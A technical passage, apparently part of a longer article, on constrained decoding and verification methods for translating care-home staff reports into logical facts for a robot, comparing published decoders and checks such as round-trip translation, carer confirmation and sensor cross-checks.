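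A few extra seconds matter little for the care-home robot. The proof about the core needs no change, provided the program passes on only the literals, not the draft. Chavan expects a draft could also recover facts that a model tends to leave out, such as the missing email in the test of small models, because the draft would mention both actions before the constrained step began. The final step can still lose information. Galeone and colleagues found a few answers in which the reasoning was right but the answer field was wrong, so the draft is worth keeping where staff can read it.

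A draft can't add a predicate to the vocabulary. If the model correctly writes in its draft that Mrs Ahmed's speech is slurred, it still needs `other_event(ahmed)` to report this. But drafting does make the probability removed by the mask easier to interpret, because after a draft the model is much less likely to give high probability to output in another format. If the mask still removes most of the probability at a predicate name, the most likely explanation is that the vocabulary has no predicate for what happened.

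## Constraints and checks that reach beyond syntax

The care-home grammar treats each literal separately, so the model may write that Mrs Ahmed asked for help and, on the next line, that she refused it. A mask can prevent this if it also depends on what the model has already written. Several research groups have built decoders of this kind, mostly for plans and program code. Such a decoder can keep an output consistent, though the output may still be false.

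### Rules about combinations of literals

Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo (2026), in *SEM-CTRL*, attach logical rules to a grammar. They use answer set programming, a logic language in which a line starting with `:-` lists conditions that must not all be true at once. In slightly simplified notation, two rules for the robot would be

```
:- asked_for_help(P), refused_help(P).
:- in_room(P,R), in_room(P,S), R != S.
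```

The upper rule forbids the same person from both asking and refusing, and the lower one forbids placing a person in two rooms. Each resident then has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible combinations (fallen or not; asked, refused or neither; kitchen, bedroom or neither). With two residents and four combinations of smoke, that leaves 18 × 18 × 4 = 1,296 of the 4,096 sets of facts.

During generation, the SEM-CTRL engine tracks every possible parse of the text so far. For each candidate token, a solver checks whether at least one of these parses can accept the token without breaking a rule. Suppose the robot's model has correctly written `fallen(ahmed)` and `in_room(ahmed,kitchen)`, then wrongly adds `asked_for_help(ahmed)`, and now starts on the refusal. The mask permits `refused_help(` because Mrs Brown might have refused help, but it then blocks `ahmed`, leaving only `brown`.

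Without the rule, the contradiction would have been harmless, because the robot would still have stayed with Mrs Ahmed. Instead, the robot calls the nurse against her wishes and stores a refusal that Mrs Brown never made. Applying the rules to the finished output would be safer. A contradiction would then indicate an error, and the program could request a new translation or alert a person.

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in program code. In one example, a model declares a variable to be constant and later tries to change it. A decoder that enforces the rules of the language blocks the change, but the model can't go back and correct the declaration. In such cases, the model typically fills the rest of the program with blank space, comments or ever longer arithmetic.

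### Deciding which tokens to block

For the robot's two rules, a table of twelve facts is enough to work out which tokens can still lead to an allowed output. Doing this for program code is much harder. ChopChop treats an unfinished text as the set of all programs it could become. The user supplies functions called pruners, which remove the programs that break a rule, and the decoder permits a token only if some program remains.

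In one example, the model has to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. After `1+2`, the decoder blocks a plus sign, because that would complete the number 2, which is even. It permits another 2, because the text could still become `1+221`. No algorithm can decide for every rule whether a partial text can still become valid, even where testing a finished program is easy. The pruner that checks TypeScript types therefore lets through some partial programs that have no valid completion, and a final check rejects them.

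*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose solver to enforce rules against three faults in C programs: dividing by a number that may be zero, reading a variable before it has a value, and following a pointer that may not point to anything. It represents the unwritten parts of the program as unknowns in a logical formula, and the solver looks for a safe way to fill them in.

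Maghera and colleagues tested this on 77 programming tasks with CodeLlama 13B. Depending on the temperature, 22% to 25% of the solver's checks reached the five-second limit without an answer. When that happens, the decoder can reject the token, which may block a correct program, or accept it and leave the decision to a later check. In the experiment, the decoder accepted these tokens but could not backtrack if a later check found a fault. The paper gives examples of faults that the decoder blocked, but no success rate for whole programs.

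Robot plans need rules about the order of actions, such as opening the dishwasher before putting a plate in. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one automaton to constrain the tokens within each action and another to constrain the sequence of actions and track the state of the objects. For a typical task, the two together need less than 2 gigabytes of memory, whereas a single automaton for both would need 107 terabytes. Like SHIM, the method also corrects some of the distortion that plain masking causes.

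### Valid plans that fail

Three of these studies compared the extra rules with a mask for syntax alone:

| Study | Task | No constraint | Syntax only | Extra rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albinhassan and colleagues | restack blocks, 50 problems | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Nagy and colleagues | write TypeScript that compiles, 72 tasks | 72% | 60% | 86% |
| Yidou-Weng and colleagues | plan household chores, 342 tasks | 21% | 1% | 90% |

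The top row shows results for Llama 70B, the middle row for three coding models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the bottom row for Llama 3 8B. Constraining syntax alone never helped. In the household tasks, it made the model write the shortest well-formed plans. About 97% of these ran without an error, but almost none achieved anything, just as an empty care-home report is well-formed but useless.

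With the extra rules, every plan for the blocks puzzle was legal, but 60% still ended in the wrong arrangement. Albinhassan and colleagues therefore added a tree search, which tries many continuations and scores each by its distance from the goal. This raised the success rate from 40% to 98%. Ma and Hu (2025), in *Logically Constrained Decoding*, found a similar gap between legality and success in chess. Without constraints, language models played 900 games against a chess program, and 897 ended with an illegal move. When a mask allowed only legal moves, the models lost 898 of 900 games and drew the other two.

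The care-home robot can't use the tree search, because nobody can write a program that scores how far a list of literals is from what a carer meant. Albinhassan and colleagues had the same problem with their test closest to the robot's task, which was to extract information from text and write it as JSON. They ran that test without the extra rules or the search, and measured only whether the JSON was well-formed.

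Yidou-Weng and colleagues likewise left out the goal-interpretation part of their benchmark. Models typically fail there by omitting or misreading predicates, and they note that a constraint cannot supply the correct ones. When the goal is already formal, the rules contain most of the solution. A search through the household rules without a language model solved 84% of the tasks.

### What the two rules catch in the care home

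The robot's rules exclude two of the seven example errors in the earlier table. One is the added contradiction, and the other is `asked_for_help(ahmed)` in place of `fallen(ahmed)`, which is excluded because that output also contained her refusal. The other five errors produce consistent outputs. For example, if the model replaces the refusal with a request, the output states that Mrs Ahmed has fallen in the kitchen and asked for help. This is neither contradictory nor even unusual, so the nurse comes despite her refusal.

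A rule can also block a correct translation. Mrs Ahmed might ask a carer to help her up and refuse the nurse, and a correct translation would then need both predicates. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used general rules about which objects allow which actions, and on one benchmark these rejected 17% of the reference plans, which were correct. The room rule is safer because nobody is in two rooms at once, but it can still fail. If a carer types that Mrs Ahmed has walked from the bedroom to the kitchen, the model may write the bedroom first, and the mask then blocks the kitchen.

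### When the grammar depends on the robot's beliefs

Both rules compare literals within one report. An engineer could also keep each report consistent with the belief base by generating a new grammar before every report. While the robot believes `in_room(ahmed,bedroom)`, for example, the grammar would omit `in_room(ahmed,kitchen)`, so the belief base could never place Ahmed in two rooms at once.

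Suppose the robot wrongly believes that Mrs Ahmed is in the bedroom because an earlier report confused the two residents. A carer now types that she is in the kitchen. The model generates `in_room(ahmed,` and gives `kitchen` a probability of 0.98 and `bedroom` 0.02. The mask removes `kitchen` because it contradicts the existing belief, so the robot receives `in_room(ahmed,bedroom)`. The correct report has therefore confirmed the wrong belief, as will every later report about her room, and the robot goes to the bedroom when she asks for help.

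The error is permanent unless something other than a typed report changes the belief. It can arise even if the belief was correct at first. For example, Mrs Ahmed may have been in the bedroom at ten o'clock and walked to the kitchen at eleven.

A false refusal is more dangerous. While the robot believes `refused_help(ahmed)`, the grammar blocks `asked_for_help(ahmed)`, so a carer can't tell the robot that she wants help after all. Proofs about the core don't reveal this problem because the model checker doesn't test the assumption that the robot eventually believes a correct report.

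Meta-Ctrl also starts from the robot's beliefs, and Yidou-Weng and colleagues point out that its guarantee is relative to "the robot's believed state". They suggest that a decoder could track several possible states instead of one. Starting from beliefs is reasonable for planning, because a plan has to start from some picture of the world and a failed action often reveals a false belief, as when the robot reaches for the dishwasher door and finds it already open. The care-home robot, however, uses reports to correct its beliefs, so those beliefs shouldn't determine which reports it can receive. The grammar should allow both rooms every time, and the core should delete the old room when a new one arrives.

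### What no decoder can check

A decoder works with two strings: the prompt x, which contains the report, and the output y. It can enforce any relation between x and y that a program can compute, if necessary by testing the finished output and discarding it if it fails. The robot's two rules concern only y. The decoder can also enforce a rule that depends on current beliefs if the prompt lists those beliefs.

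Whether y agrees with the world depends on facts outside x and y. Suppose a carer reports on Monday and again on Tuesday, in the same words, that Mrs Ahmed is on the kitchen floor. The report is right on Monday, but on Tuesday the carer has mixed up the names and the person on the floor is Mrs Brown. The prompt is identical on both days, so the decoder computes identical masks and allows the same output, even though that output is false on Tuesday.

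Checking whether a set of literals agrees with the report's meaning is harder, because the meaning depends largely on the text. The check requires a definition of a match that a computer can test. If a program could make this judgement for the robot, it could test all 4,096 sets and pick the right one, and the robot would no longer need a language model.

If the input's meaning is already formal, a decoder can enforce it. In another of Nagy and colleagues' experiments, the model had to rewrite a short program in an equivalent form. ChopChop allowed only programs that a list of algebraic rules could derive from the original. Across three models, ten tasks and five temperatures, this produced an equivalent program in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 39 when the mask enforced only the grammar and 26 with no mask. In the care-home example, the counterpart to the input program would be a form on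 which the carer selects a person, a room and an event.

For free text, an engineer can enforce only rough substitutes for meaning. For example, a rule could allow only residents whose names appear in the report. It would stop the model from inventing a fall for somebody the carer never mentioned, but it would allow `refused_help(brown)`, because the report about Mrs Ahmed also names Mrs Brown. It would also block every resident if the carer typed only "she's down again".

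*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a more ambitious check on finished translations. It uses a formal grammar of English to derive the possible logical readings of a sentence, and certifies a translation if it is equivalent to at least one of them. The certificate is sound only if every derived reading is acceptable, so a translation of an ambiguous sentence could pass even if it expresses a reading the writer didn't intend. The check would also reject some of the robot's correct translations. "She told Mrs Brown not to call anyone" is not logically equivalent to `refused_help(ahmed)`, so that translation would fail unless somebody added a rule connecting the two.

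### Comparing two translations

After decoding, the program can compare the result with another translation, a person's judgement or a sensor reading. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) calls verifying meaning an open challenge. Solvers can rigorously check part of the meaning, while language models can assess all of it but without any guarantee of correctness.

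*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks a language model's reasoning by translating each step into Prolog, a logic programming language, once directly and once after restating the step more strictly. If the two versions differ substantially, the system attributes the problem to the translation instead of the reasoning. On 240 human-checked pieces of reasoning, it detected faulty reasoning with an F1 score of 70.7 out of 100, the highest of the methods tested. F1 accounts for both missed faults and false alarms. Removing either translation or the audit that compares them lowered the score.

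The score concerns faults in reasoning, so it doesn't measure how many wrong translations the comparison finds. Feedback from the audit raised the share of cases that passed from 53.4% to 81.4%, but most of the gain came from repairing Prolog that was malformed or wouldn't run, and a grammar would have prevented many of those errors.

The robot's program could translate each report twice and alert a person whenever the two sets of facts differed. This would catch errors that come and go, such as an occasional missing refusal. If 2% of translations were wrong and the errors were independent, both would be wrong for only 0.04% of reports. But a model that mistranslates a sentence once will often do so again. If half of the errors recurred in identical form, 1% of reports would still contain an undetected error, or about two a week at 30 reports a day.

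Agreement between two translations can even be misleading. In the earlier masking example, the robot received `asked_for_help` 60% of the time and the correct `refused_help` 40%. Two such translations agree on the wrong name 36% of the time and on the right one 16%, so when they agree, they are wrong 69% of the time, compared with 60% for a single translation. If the software always takes the most likely token, the two translations are identical and comparing them is useless. Making one translation without a mask, or with a different model, would help because the two would share fewer errors.

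### Reading the literals back to the carer

The program could also turn the literals back into sentences and ask the carer to confirm them. Fixed templates like those in JaKtA are better for this than a language model, which might hide an odd result by rewording it. For `refused_help(brown)`, the screen would show "Mrs Brown has refused help", and a carer who had just typed that Mrs Ahmed didn't want anyone called would probably notice the mistake.

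A missing fact is harder to spot, so the screen should also show what the robot is about to do. The carer is more likely to notice a missing refusal from "The robot will call the nurse to Mrs Ahmed" than from a list that omits it. If the carer doesn't answer within about a minute, the robot should act on the fall and leave out the unconfirmed refusal.

This check fails when the carer has made the same mistake. A carer who has confused the two residents will confirm the wrong name, and one who thinks of a refused lunch as refused help will confirm that mistake too. People also get used to pressing "yes". Dantas and colleagues list asking the user to resolve ambiguities as one of the best current practices, but add that it reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

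The published measurements are of automatic versions. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate rules from two Texas legal codes into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A formal tool then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. By an automatic measure, rules that failed this check changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed. A failed check is thus a useful warning, although rules that pass may also have changed in meaning.

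This round trip would miss the robot's most troublesome error. If the first translation loses the refusal, the English version contains only the fall and the room, and translating it back gives the same two literals. The program has to compare the English version with the original report instead. *FMC* (2025) describes such a comparison for mathematical competition problems and reports that it makes meaning checks more accurate, despite some noise. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), also about mathematics, combines it with direct inspection by a language model, numerical tests and a test for statements that are true for trivial reasons. Any substantive mismatch prevents automatic acceptance, since no single check is enough. These results do not show how many errors a busy carer would notice.

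### Comparing with a sensor

A sensor is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on the carer's text, so it can also catch the carer's mistakes. If the carer reports that Mrs Ahmed is in the kitchen but her wristband tag shows her in the bedroom, the program can alert somebody to check.

Many facts can't be checked against a sensor. No device in the care home can detect that Mrs Ahmed refused help, and a motion detector can't tell her from Mrs Brown. A sensor and a carer's typed report may also share an error. For example, steam from a kettle can set off the smoke detector and also lead a carer to report smoke. If the carer typed the report only because the alarm sounded, it adds no evidence.

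Sensors also make errors. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues tried Meta-Ctrl on a real robot arm with a depth camera, all 60 plans were valid, but perception failed in 4 runs. A care home should therefore not let a silent sensor cancel a report of a fall. Either source should be enough to send somebody, and a disagreement should only prompt a person to check. There seems to be no published test of comparing reports with sensor readings in a hybrid BDI agent, so it is unknown how many false beliefs this would remove.
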